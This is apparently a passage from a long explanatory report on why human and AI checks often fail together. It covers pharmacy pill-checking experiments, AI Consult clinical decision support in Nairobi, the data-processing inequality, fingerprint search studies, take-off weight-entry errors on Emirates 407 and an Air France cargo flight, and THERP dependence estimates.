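The students answered before they saw the AI's reading, but the 30 pharmacists could see the AI's advice from the start. Kim and colleagues' 2026 experiment on the timing of advice tested both arrangements with 50 pharmacists. In one block of 100 trials, the advice was visible throughout. In another, the pharmacists decided first, and the AI intervened only if it disagreed.

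In the decide-first block, incorrect reassurance meant that the AI showed no message after a pharmacist accepted a wrong bottle, because it had mistaken the contents for the prescribed drug. The pharmacist got no second chance to click "I was wrong", and the decision stood. A feedback page then revealed the mistake, and trust fell by about 11 points on a 100-point scale.

The details of that result are hard to interpret because two labels in the results table appear to be swapped. By design, the AI misidentified 16 correctly filled bottles per pharmacist in each block, or 800 across the 50 pharmacists. But the table lists about 800 observations per block under wrong fills that the AI misidentified, and only 76 and 90 under right fills that it misidentified. The labels also imply that pharmacists rejected 24% of those right fills before receiving any advice, whereas the 30 pharmacists in the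 earlier trial rejected only about 5% of right fills when working without AI.

Swapping the labels resolves both problems but changes one of the main findings. Kim and colleagues conclude that timing mattered only when the AI rejected a correct fill, and that in those cases pharmacists lost the most trust if the AI had challenged their correct decision. With the labels swapped, this finding applies to cases where a pharmacist had rightly rejected a wrong drug and the AI urged them to reconsider. Trust fell by 18.1 points in those cases. It fell by 11.1 points when the AI had silently made the same mistake as the pharmacist, although that figure comes from only 22 observations.

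Kim and colleagues suggest that pharmacists lose less trust in the AI when they made the same error, because they share the blame. The students, by contrast, lost the most trust when the AI had confirmed their mistake. The pharmacists' result is also hard to explain by outcome bias alone, since a shared mistake is the one that sends the wrong drug to a patient.

The corrected table also gives evidence on whether people and AI systems struggle with the same pills. Before receiving any AI advice, pharmacists accepted 95 of the 1,045 wrong bottles that the AI would flag (9%) and 22 of the 90 that it would approve (24%). A pharmacist was more than two and a half times as likely to miss a wrong bottle if the AI missed it too.

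These figures suggest that the pharmacist and the AI are dependent checks, meaning they tend to fail on the same cases. Similar-looking pills are a likely cause, because 93% of the AI's errors in the experiment were mix-ups between medicines of the same colour and shape. Kim and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they excluded observations with extreme changes in trust. Those exclusions are too few to explain the gap, but the calculation depends on the labels being swapped.

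### From students to professionals

These studies do not show whether professionals resist false reassurance better than students. The pharmacists rejected 48 of the 60 wrong bottles that the AI approved, or 80%, which is close to the 81.2% they rejected without AI. That 80% cannot be compared with the students' 24.2%, because it covers all the pharmacists, most of whom would probably have spotted the wrong drug anyway, while the 24.2% covers only students who had already made a mistake. The equivalent figure would be the share of pharmacists who correct themselves after accepting a wrong bottle and then seeing the AI approve it, and none of these studies reports it.

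The pharmacists also differed from Sarah in that their own mistakes did not affect the AI's input. The students' choices did determine the AI's input, but the students were solving abstract puzzles under time pressure, with no training in the task and no patient at risk. Sarah's professional habits might lead her to look again. But she might also be more certain than a student that she had picked correctly, and a confirmation from the AI would then give her even less reason to check.

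Some findings appear in both groups. People often reconsider when an AI objects, which helps if they are wrong and can mislead them if they are right. AI errors also reduce trust more than correct advice increases it. Among the 50 pharmacists, trust changed by an average of 15.8 points after an incorrect AI prediction and 3.0 points after a correct one.

Those ratings came after immediate feedback, as the students' did. In a real pharmacy, pharmacists can easily discover a false alarm by looking again and finding the right pills, but they often don't learn of false approvals. Their trust may therefore come to depend mostly on how often the system raises false alarms, and they could come to trust a system highly because it rarely raises an alarm, even as it approves their mistakes.

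## Information a person leaves out before the AI sees the case

In the pill experiments, a better AI could have caught every wrong bottle, because the photograph showed the pills. A clinical note may not contain the evidence an AI would need to catch an error. Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner comes to a clinic with a headache after a minor fall. The drug makes bleeding inside the skull more likely. If the clinician's note doesn't mention the drug, an AI that checks the note has no direct way to learn about it.

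Information about her reaches the AI through a chain:

**patient → clinician's observation → note → AI output**

A medicine may be missing from the record because the patient didn't think to mention it or the clinician didn't ask. The clinician may also have heard about it and forgotten to write it down, or left it out because it seemed irrelevant.

Clinicians can't write down everything about a patient, and what they choose to record probably depends on what they already suspect. A clinician who thinks a headache is a migraine will ask about nausea and flashing lights and record the answers, so the note will read like a description of a migraine. If the AI also diagnoses a migraine from that note, its diagnosis may reflect little more than the clinician's choice of details.

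### The data-processing inequality

A basic result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, puts a limit on what an AI can get out of a note. Suppose X → Y → Z is a chain in which Z depends on X only through Y. Then:

**I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)**

I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, which is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For the clinic, the result becomes:

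**I(patient; AI output) ≤ I(patient; note) ≤ I(patient; observation)**

Processing can lose information about the patient but can't create it, so the note can't contain more than the clinician observed, and an AI whose only source on the case is the note can't extract more information about the patient than the note contains.

The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information that Y and Z together give about X:

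**I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)**

The vertical bar means "given". I(X; Z | Y) is zero because Z adds no information about X once Y is known. I(X; Y | Z) can't be negative. So I(X; Y) is at least as large as I(X; Z).

In an invented example, 10 of 100 patients with headaches take a blood thinner. The clinician records this for five of them, and the other 95 notes don't mention it and are otherwise alike. Before anyone reads the notes, the uncertainty about whether a given patient takes a blood thinner is 0.47 bits. The notes remove 0.19 bits of it on average, so the AI's output can contain at most 0.19 bits about blood thinner use, however capable the model is. The AI can't distinguish the five unrecorded patients from the other 90. It can ask about blood thinners in all 95 cases, which means 90 unnecessary questions, or ask in none and miss all five.

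### What the inequality allows

The AI is limited to what the note contains, but the note may contain more than the clinician understood. A clinician can record a dangerous combination of symptoms without recognising the danger, and an AI with better medical knowledge could then draw a conclusion that the clinician missed.

General knowledge also helps an AI with gaps. Real notes differ in other details, and if one of the 95 mentions an artificial heart valve, the AI could point out that the patient is much more likely to be taking a blood thinner. It could also notice that an adult's recorded weight would suit a baby, or that a note about a fever gives no temperature, though it wouldn't learn the temperature that way. These inferences apply general knowledge to information already in the note, so they don't break the inequality.

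Somebody has to go back to the patient to find information missing from the notes, and an AI can prompt them to do so. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came to a clinic in Nairobi, Kenya, with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. An AI tool reading her notes prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day.

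The AI had no information about the whoosh, only a heart rate that didn't fit well with a simple cold. Its alert led Njeri to make a new observation, and after that the original chain no longer described the case. This is one story from a clinician who likes the tool, but it shows how a check can improve its own input by prompting a clinician to gather more information.

An AI can also question the patient directly. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur and Li (2026) report on AMIE, a system that took patients' histories before their urgent-care appointments. The AI therefore gets the history without a clinician first selecting what to include, although patients can still leave things out. Human supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether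 AMIE learns more from patients than a clinician would.

### A check that reads notes as clinicians type them

Njeri's tool is AI Consult, which Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses to check its clinicians' work. It runs on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, through a partnership between Penda and OpenAI. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

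Whenever a clinician finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the model everything entered so far. The model returns a colour and, where needed, advice. Green means no concerns, yellow is an advisory the clinician can open, and red is a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Korom and colleagues put the number of visits at 39,849, although the two groups in their tables add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. The main results cover the period from March onwards, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool:

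| Type of error | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Investigations (tests) | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These error rates are estimates calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error (about 11 for history-taking and 18 for diagnosis).

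The largest reduction was in history-taking errors, which affect much of the AI's input. Penda had set up the tool, AI Consult, to flag missing information such as vital signs, whose absence triggered a red alert. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long among clinicians who saw the alerts, compared with 490 in the other group, where the tool ran silently. Clinicians who saw the alerts also seem to have learned what the tool would flag. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group.

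Asking for more information creates extra work, as the 90 unnecessary questions in the headache example suggest. In early tests, AI Consult raised too many red alerts about missing parts of the patient's history. Penda's team thought the requests were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed clinicians' routines too much, so they made the threshold more lenient. Even after that change, clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. One clinician complained that it "takes much time" because of the documentation needed.

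### When the detail was never entered

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study. Because AI Consult also ran silently for the clinicians without access, the reviewers could check in every case what it had flagged or would have flagged:

| What the reviewers found | Reports |
|---|---|
| Alerts might have prevented or reduced harm, but the clinician couldn't see them or didn't act on them | 6 |
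| The tool failed to suggest a safer course | 3 |
| The tool could not have helped, because the necessary detail was never entered or the patient left early | 3 |

At most three of the 12 cases depended on information that never reached the AI. Cases in which a useful alert had no effect were twice as common, and they included both deaths among the reports. One of the patients who died was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician had no access to the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

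This doesn't mean that omissions cause little harm. Staff file a report when they learn that something has gone wrong, and an omission can keep them from learning it. If the woman with the headache goes home and has her bleed treated at another hospital, Penda may never hear about it. Twelve reports are also too few for a reliable breakdown.

### Raters who read the same notes

The physicians on the rating panel never met the patients. They read the history, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan that the clinician had entered, much the same material the AI had read. A diagnosis of migraine that fits an incomplete note would have looked right to them as well. The error rates in the table therefore leave out mistakes hidden by omissions, in both groups.

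The ratings may also overstate the improvement in history-taking. In the notes, a clinician who asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer looks the same as one who never asked. If AI Consult led clinicians to record more of what they already knew, the raters would have counted fewer errors even if the questioning had not improved. The physicians' ratings showed a 32% reduction in history errors, or 25% after adjustment for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the notes, and both models' ratings showed a larger reduction, of about 46%. The researchers suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it, since the clinicians had been getting feedback on their notes from a similar model.

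Better record-keeping still helps the AI check, because it gives the model more information. But the model's approval remained weak evidence that a case was sound. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where AI Consult's final rating of the diagnosis was red, and in 21% of those where it was green. They found the errors in the green visits by reading the record, so missing details can't fully explain why the tool didn't flag them. Some of the 21% may reflect disagreement among doctors, since two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error.

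### Evidence from outside the notes

Patients' own reports don't depend on what the clinician wrote. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients answered. These reports also have their own problems. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they felt someone had taken their complaint seriously.

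*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of the tool that put more weight on outcomes. The researchers assigned 103 of Penda's clinicians to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned on days 3 and 14 to find out whether treatment had failed, without knowing which group the patient was in. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

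Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI. Adjustment still makes sense because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group.

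The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, but not a small benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The written records did improve again. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Visits were hardly any longer this time, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups. But clinicians often didn't follow the alerts fully, and a request for missing information helps only if the clinician gets that information. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%.

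Together, the two studies give good evidence that AI Consult improves records and some evidence that it improves decisions. Neither shows a clear benefit to patients or measures how often a missing detail misled both the clinician and the AI.

### Models given incomplete questions

AI Consult's instructions specify what a complete record should include. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested whether models detect gaps without such instructions. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI published for evaluating models, deleted the second half of the user's last message in each, and gave the results to four models. A response counted as appropriate if it acknowledged that information was missing, expressed uncertainty or asked a question, and as over-commitment if it gave a confident, definitive answer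 instead.

AI models also did the grading. In the original run GPT-5.5 graded every answer, including its own. Afrasyab then had each model's answers graded by models from the three other companies. A separate test used multiple-choice exam questions with the description of the patient removed and an added option to say that there was not enough information:

| Model | Over-commitment, graded by GPT-5.5 | Over-commitment, graded by other companies' models | Picked a medical answer with the patient description removed |
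|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% | 15% |

Lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain these failures, because all four models scored between 92% and 96% when given the full exam questions. The prompt in the multiple-choice test also included a statement that the "not enough information" option might be the right one. The ranking of the models is less certain, because the samples are small and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the conversations but worst on the exam questions.

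The true rates of over-commitment may be higher than the table suggests. Two independent clinicians graded a sample of 50 answers and judged 48% and 30% of them over-confident, while the four AI graders' figures for the same answers ranged from 16% to 34%. The clinicians' disagreement may reflect a reasonable difference in approach, since one doctor might want more information before giving any advice, while another would accept conditional advice with a warning.

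The deletions were also crude. Afrasyab examined the 33 different prompts behind that sample and found that 14 were still answerable and seven were administrative or rewriting tasks, for which a confident answer may be fine. In 24 of the 33, the message stopped mid-word, which makes the gap obvious, whereas a note that leaves out a blood thinner can consist of complete, fluent sentences. Afrasyab expects fluent omissions to be the hardest to notice, which is plausible, but the data don't show it. Both clinicians judged the answers to fluent prompts more favourably than the answers to prompts cut off mid-word, but only 12 answers were to fluent prompts, and some of those prompts may have lost nothing important.

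Afrasyab's study is best read as a small pilot. Its sole author founded the company that paid for it, examined the prompts and served as a third human grader, although the figures of 48% and 30% come from the two clinicians with no such ties. The study still shows that current models sometimes answer confidently when half of a message is missing, so a designer can't assume that a model will prompt the user for the missing information.

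### Fingerprints and the features an examiner marks

Fingerprint searches allow a more direct comparison between raw and human-processed input. When investigators find a print at a crime scene, software can search a database for a match. It can use the image itself, features that a human examiner has marked on it, or both. The most important features are minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits.

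The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared these options in a test of fingerprint software. Indovina, Dvornychenko and colleagues (2012), in *ELFT-EFS Evaluation of Latent Fingerprint Technologies*, searched for the same prints in a database of about 100,000 people with different inputs each time. Certified examiners had marked the features. For the three most accurate programs, the table shows how often the right person came first in the results:

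| Program's maker | Image only | Image and marked minutiae | Marked minutiae only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagem | 63.4% | 65.6% | 40.4% |
| NEC | 57.7% | 67.0% | 47.4% |
| 3M Cogent | 59.6% | 66.3% | 45.9% |

Each program did 10 to 23 percentage points worse without the image than with the image alone. This fits the data-processing inequality, because the examiner's markings come from the image and leave out most of it.

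Adding the markings to the image improved the results, even though they contain no information about the finger that isn't already in the image. This is consistent with the inequality, which limits how much information is available, because a particular program may not extract all of it. The examiners could see ridges in a smudged print that the software of the time failed to find, so their markings made that information easier to use.

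The precision of the markings mattered most when the software had only the markings to search with. For some prints, Indovina and colleagues also had examiners mark the features while looking at the matching print, which would be impossible in a real search. These near-ideal markings raised accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points in searches without the image, but by only 4 to 6 points when the software also had the image.

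In one version of the test, leaving debatable minutiae out of the input made the results worse in every case. The programs could make use of uncertain points, though an examiner might reasonably think that a cleaner set of markings is better.

An examiner can also leave out a whole print. Examiners judged that 17.6% of the prints in the test could not be used to identify anyone, yet at least one program ranked the right person first for nearly half of those. If an examiner sets such a print aside, no search takes place and nobody finds out that it would have worked. Conversely, a certified examiner could have identified nearly half of the 17.8% of prints that all the programs missed.

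### How much the markings vary

Fingerprint examiners often disagree about what to mark. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2016), in *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints*, analysed markings by 170 examiners, with an average of 12 marking each crime-scene print. Half of the sets of markings included at least one feature that no other examiner had marked. Two randomly chosen examiners agreed only 65% of the time on whether the ridges at a randomly chosen marked location were clear.

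Poor image quality explains part of this, but examiners also missed features that were easy to see. Of the 640 features that every examiner except one marked, 610 were in areas that the examiners as a group considered clear. The researchers chose harder prints than average to get borderline cases, so examiners may agree more in routine work. *Accuracy and reliability of feature selection by Chinese fingerprint examiners* reports that the same examiner's markings can also vary. Two searches for the same print may therefore start from different inputs, and those differences affect a search more when it relies on markings alone.

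The NIST figures are old, and search software has improved since. ROC (2026), a company that sells such software, reports that its program failed to rank the right print first in 1.9% of searches on one FBI dataset in NIST's current evaluation. This result can't be compared with the older ones because the prints are different, and ROC's figure doesn't show how much the best programs still gain or lose from human markings.

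An examiner then compares the crime-scene print with the software's list of candidates. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) slipped 3,680 such lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the matching print. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called the comparison inconclusive. False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, even when the true match appeared further down. Poor markings could therefore push the true match down the list and also make the examiner more likely to accept a wrong candidate above it.

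## Repeated checks that start from the same wrong entry

One wrong entry can pass through a series of checks if each check takes its figures from an earlier one. Accident investigators have shown how this happens in airline cockpits by reconstructing some take-off preparations almost second by second. The crews used conventional calculation software, not AI, but the software depended on what somebody typed, just as an AI does if it reads only a person's record of a case.

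### Emirates flight 407

On the night of 20 March 2009, an Airbus A340 with 275 people on board was about to leave Melbourne for Dubai. Its crew had to work out the flap and engine settings and the speed at which to raise the nose, all of which depend on the plane's weight. The flight computer already had the correct take-off weight of 361.9 tonnes, but the crew did the calculation on a laptop that wasn't connected to the plane's systems, so someone had to type in the weight.

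The first officer meant to enter a weight of 362.9 tonnes, which included an extra tonne for last-minute changes, but he typed 262.9. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on the accident, *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), concludes that he most likely hit the 2 key instead of the 3 next to it. The laptop then calculated speeds and settings for a plane 100 tonnes lighter, and he copied them onto the flight plan along with the wrong weight.

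The airline's procedures included several checks between that point and take-off:

| Check | What the crew had to compare | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Captain's check of the laptop | Weight typed into the laptop and weight in the flight computer | The captain began the check but was probably distracted |
| Spoken weight check | The same two weights, aloud | The crew skipped it |
| Data entry check | Speeds and settings in the flight computer and on the flight plan | They matched, because both sets came from the laptop |
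| Take-off data check | Weight in the flight computer and weight on the flight plan | The check is silent, so nobody knows whether the crew did it |
| Loadsheet check | The same two weights, aloud | The first officer misread the wrong weight, then "corrected" it |
| Green dot speed check | A speed from the flight computer and the same speed from the laptop | The captain accepted 265 knots although the laptop's figure was 225 |

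Only the data entry check compared two copies of the same result. It could reveal a mistake in copying the speeds from the laptop, but not a wrong weight, because correctly copied speeds would have matched no matter what weight the first officer had typed.

The other five checks could have exposed the mistake, because each compared the laptop's figure with one that didn't depend on it. They failed because of how the crew carried them out. Unlike a medicine missing from a clinical note, the correct weight was available in the cockpit the whole time.

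In the loadsheet check, the first officer correctly read 361.9 tonnes from the flight computer. He then had to read 262.9 from the flight plan, but he said 326.9 and immediately changed it to 362.9. He assumed he had copied the number wrongly from the laptop, so he changed the 2 on the flight plan to a 3. The captain heard two consistent weights. The flight plan now showed the right weight beside speeds calculated for the wrong one, so anyone who looked at it later would have seen no sign of the error.

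The last chance to catch the mistake was to compare the two figures for green dot speed, the speed at which the plane flies most efficiently with its flaps and wheels up. Green dot speed depends only on weight and altitude, and the figures should have been within 2 knots of each other, but they differed by 40. The captain hesitated, then said "yes". The ATSB suggests he expected any difference to be in the last digit, which was 5 in both numbers. He had also read the laptop's 225 aloud a minute or so earlier, and the first officer had answered "checked", probably out of habit, without comparing it with anything.

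This check also had a design flaw. The airline's guide let the captain take the green dot speed from a printed handbook instead of the laptop. A captain who looked up the speed for the correct weight would have found that it agreed with the flight computer's, and the laptop's calculation would have gone unchecked.

### Why 262.9 tonnes did not look wrong

The wrong weight was an ordinary one for this plane, which had weighed 324.2, 246.3 and 266.5 tonnes on its three previous take-offs. All four pilots on board had also seen take-off figures very similar to the wrong ones in this type of aircraft. A program that checked only the laptop entry would have had little basis for flagging it, however intelligent the program was. It would have needed the other weight to catch the error, which it could then have done by simple subtraction.

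The first officer noticed that one of the laptop's results, a temperature used to set engine thrust, looked high. He meant to look into it but was distracted, and he believed that later checks would reveal any inaccuracy. Having many checks can weaken each one when people rely on the others to catch errors.

At 145 knots the captain called for the first officer to raise the nose, but the plane was too slow to lift off and its tail struck the runway. The captain applied full thrust. The plane ran off the end of the runway before it became airborne, and it hit a light and several antennae. The crew dumped fuel and returned to Melbourne, and the ATSB (2009) reported no injuries.

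### The Air France cargo flight

Typing slips like this one are easier to catch if two people do the whole calculation separately. Air France required this of its Boeing 777 pilots, who each had their own laptop-style device. On 22 May 2015, a captain and co-pilot preparing a cargo flight from Paris to Mexico City followed the procedure, but both entered 243 tonnes instead of 343 and got identical results.

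France's accident investigator, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), traced the two errors in *Serious incident on 22 May 2015 at Paris* (2019). The co-pilot added up the weights in his head and got 243. The captain worked out the correct figure of 343 but typed 243. The investigators couldn't establish whether he had heard the co-pilot say the wrong number, because the cockpit recording of the preparations had been erased by the end of the long flight. In two similar incidents at another airline, in 2009 and 2013, one pilot had mentioned a wrong weight and the other had used it.

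Two people who make unrelated mistakes will rarely arrive at the same wrong number, so an overheard figure is a plausible explanation. They could also have lost 100 tonnes independently, which is an easy slip in this kind of sum. The co-pilot made that slip again later that morning. When the final load figures arrived, he added 234.9 tonnes for the loaded plane to 106.6 tonnes of fuel and wrote down 241.5 instead of 341.5. He compared this with the 243 in his device and told the captain that it was consistent. The BEA thinks that expecting a figure around 243 may have interfered with his arithmetic.

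Meanwhile, the captain compared the weight on the final loadsheet with the weight in the flight computer. These agreed because both were correct. The wrong weights had also agreed, because the crew compared them only with each other. Comparing all the weights together would have shown the 100-tonne gap, but the airline's procedures never required this.

The flight computer also calculated take-off speeds from the correct weight. At first these were about 20 knots higher than the speeds from the pilots' devices, which surprised the captain. The crew attributed the difference to refuelling, which was still under way. Refuelling could not explain it, because more fuel would have raised the computer's speeds further.

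The mistake then removed information that could have exposed it. Because of the wrong weight, the pilots' devices had recommended a smaller flap setting than the plane needed. With that setting, the flight computer couldn't calculate any speeds once the plane weighed more than 330 tonnes. When the plane passed that weight during refuelling, the computer's speeds disappeared from the screen, and the computer no longer protected against the entry of speeds that were too low. The crew saw a message that the speeds were unavailable, but it didn't mention the lost protection, and they probably cleared it without paying much attention.

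The computer accepted the speeds they typed in from their devices. The co-pilot knew it could reject speeds that were too low, so he took this to mean that all was well. His position was much like Sarah's when she got a green light on the wrong bottle, except that the computer's check had stopped working.

The crew tried to take off with a planned nose-raising speed of 152 knots, but the plane needed 175. An automatic system kept the tail from hitting the runway, and one of the relief pilots called for full thrust. The plane crossed the far end of the runway at about 170 feet, undamaged. The crew discovered the error during the climb, when the co-pilot looked at his device again.

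The BEA describes this kind of item-by-item comparison as "A false item = a false item", meaning that the two items match but are both wrong. It adds that if pilots share the figures they enter, comparing their results can at best show that both devices work.

Since 2011, Boeing had offered an optional feature that could catch the error by comparing the weight in the pilot's device with the weight in the flight computer. This plane didn't have it. The feature might not have been foolproof, because another airline that used it complained of a frequent, less important message that looked much like the real warning. Crews routinely cleared that message and could have cleared the real warning along with it.

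### Thirty-one errors over twenty years

These were not freak events. While investigating the Emirates accident, the ATSB searched for similar cases between January 1989 and June 2009. The ATSB's *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors* (2011) describes 20 foreign cases and 11 Australian ones, including Emirates 407. Adding the two groups together gives the following totals:

| Type of error | Foreign | Australian | Total |
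|---|---|---|---|
| Crew used the wrong figure | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Crew entered a figure incorrectly | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Crew did not update a figure | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Crew used the wrong manual | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Crew left data out | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Crew did not recheck after conditions changed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the most common type of error, unlike the Emirates slip, the number is genuine and typed correctly but is the wrong one to use. A crew might, for example, enter the plane's weight without fuel where the software needs its take-off weight. A colleague who compares the entry with its source document will find that they match, and can catch the error only by asking whether the crew used the right number.

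In 2004, the crew of a Boeing 747 cargo plane in Halifax, Canada, took off using figures calculated from the plane's weight on their previous flight. All seven people on board died. In 11 of the 20 foreign cases, the tail struck the runway, and in five the plane hit an obstacle or the ground. In the Australian group, only Emirates 407 involved a tail strike, and five cases had no effect on the flight.

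The ATSB also identified 131 factors that contributed to the foreign cases. Of these, 51 were actions by individuals, such as pilots, and 41 were missing or inadequate safeguards, such as poor procedures. Among the 50 actions by flight crews, the largest group (42%) concerned monitoring and checking. Often the crew had not completed a cross-check, which was also a problem in Melbourne. The study doesn't count the checks that crews completed using figures from the same wrong entry.

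It also cannot show how often these errors happen or what share of them the checks catch. A crew that notices a wrong weight before take-off corrects it and usually has no reason to report it, so the 31 cases are mostly ones in which the checks failed. Mistakes of this kind seem to be common, though cross-checks presumably stop most of them. In a French survey that the ATSB cites in its Emirates report, half of the crews who responded at one airline had experienced errors in take-off figures or settings.

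One of the foreign cases shows how a repeated calculation can mislead. In July 2006, an Air Canada crew was preparing an Embraer 190 for a flight from Edmonton to Toronto. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Take-off Performance Calculation Error* describes how the first officer entered the 3,700 kg of fuel then in the tanks instead of the 10,200 kg planned for departure. Air traffic control later changed the runway, so the captain had to recalculate. He typed in the new runway, temperature and altimeter setting, and the software carried over the old fuel figure, as it was designed to do. The new results looked similar to the old ones, and the crew took this as a sign that they were valid.

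The results were similar because both calculations used 3,700 kg. The crew compared the figures from the fuel gauge and the flight plan, which agreed at just over 10 tonnes, but the procedures didn't require anyone to compare either figure with the one in the laptop. The plane took off safely, though the pilots noticed that it was slow to respond when they raised the nose.

In Jamaica in 2008, the crew of an Airbus A330 couldn't find the plane's performance manual, so the captain phoned a dispatcher, who calculated the speeds on a computer. The first officer then took the phone and went through the same process. The figures matched, but the dispatcher had used a weight of about 121 tonnes instead of 210. The airline's procedure called for a second dispatcher, or a duty pilot with another computer, to repeat the calculation, but both pilots got their figures from the same source.

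### How much a second check adds

Engineers who estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants have long had to account for related failures. One widely used method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), adjusts the chance that a person fails at a task according to how closely the task is related to an earlier one that failed (Swain and Guttmann, *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, 1983).

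Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its five formulas are versions of a single one:

**P(second fails | first fails) = d + (1 − d) × k**

Here k is the chance that the second task would fail if it were independent of the first, and d is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. If the first task fails, the second automatically fails too with probability d, and otherwise it fails with probability k.

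Suppose two checks each miss 1% of wrong entries on their own. The table shows how often the second fails once the first has failed, and how many of 10,000 wrong entries get past both:

| Dependence | d | Formula | Second fails after first | Entries that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | 1% | 1 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k) / 20 | about 6% | 6 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k) / 7 | about 15% | 15 |
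| High | 1/2 | (1 + k) / 2 | about 50% | 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100 |

At complete dependence, the second check adds nothing. Even low dependence lets through about six times as many errors as independent checks would.

The formula also shows why making the second check more accurate may achieve little. If the second check's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, a tenth as many errors get past two independent checks. At high dependence, however, the chance that the second check fails after the first has failed drops only from 50.5% to 50.05%. A better calculator would not have helped either crew, and neither would a better AI that worked from the same typed weight. This is one reason investigators favour systems that measure a plane's weight independently.

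The gap widens as more checks are added. Five independent checks that each miss 1% of errors would let through one wrong entry in 10 billion. If each check is highly dependent on the one before, about one in 1,500 gets through. These figures are invented, but they show how an airline with five checks could have much less protection than it would if the checks were independent.

Dependence can differ by kind of error. In the Emirates data entry check, it was complete for a wrong weight, because both sets of speeds came from that weight. The same check could have worked well for a slip in copying a speed into the flight computer. A single reliability figure for a check would hide this difference.

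Yang and Park point out that THERP's values of d had no documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate d from data, using errors by student operators on a simplified nuclear plant simulator. Their estimates for eight example pairs of tasks ranged from 20% to 100%, but each rests on only one or two trials in which both tasks failed.

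Swain and Guttmann also designed the method for people, so applying it to AI is only an illustration. Where data on an AI check exist, it's better to measure the overlap in errors directly. In Kim and colleagues' 2026 experiment, once the table's labels are corrected, the overlap between the pharmacists' misses and the AI's corresponds to a d of about 16%, close to THERP's "moderate" level. That estimate depends on only 22 bottles that both missed.

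### Software tests that copy a bug

AI systems can create the same problem when they write software tests. A test runs code with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. If an AI works out the expected answer by reading the code, a bug in the code can end up in the test.

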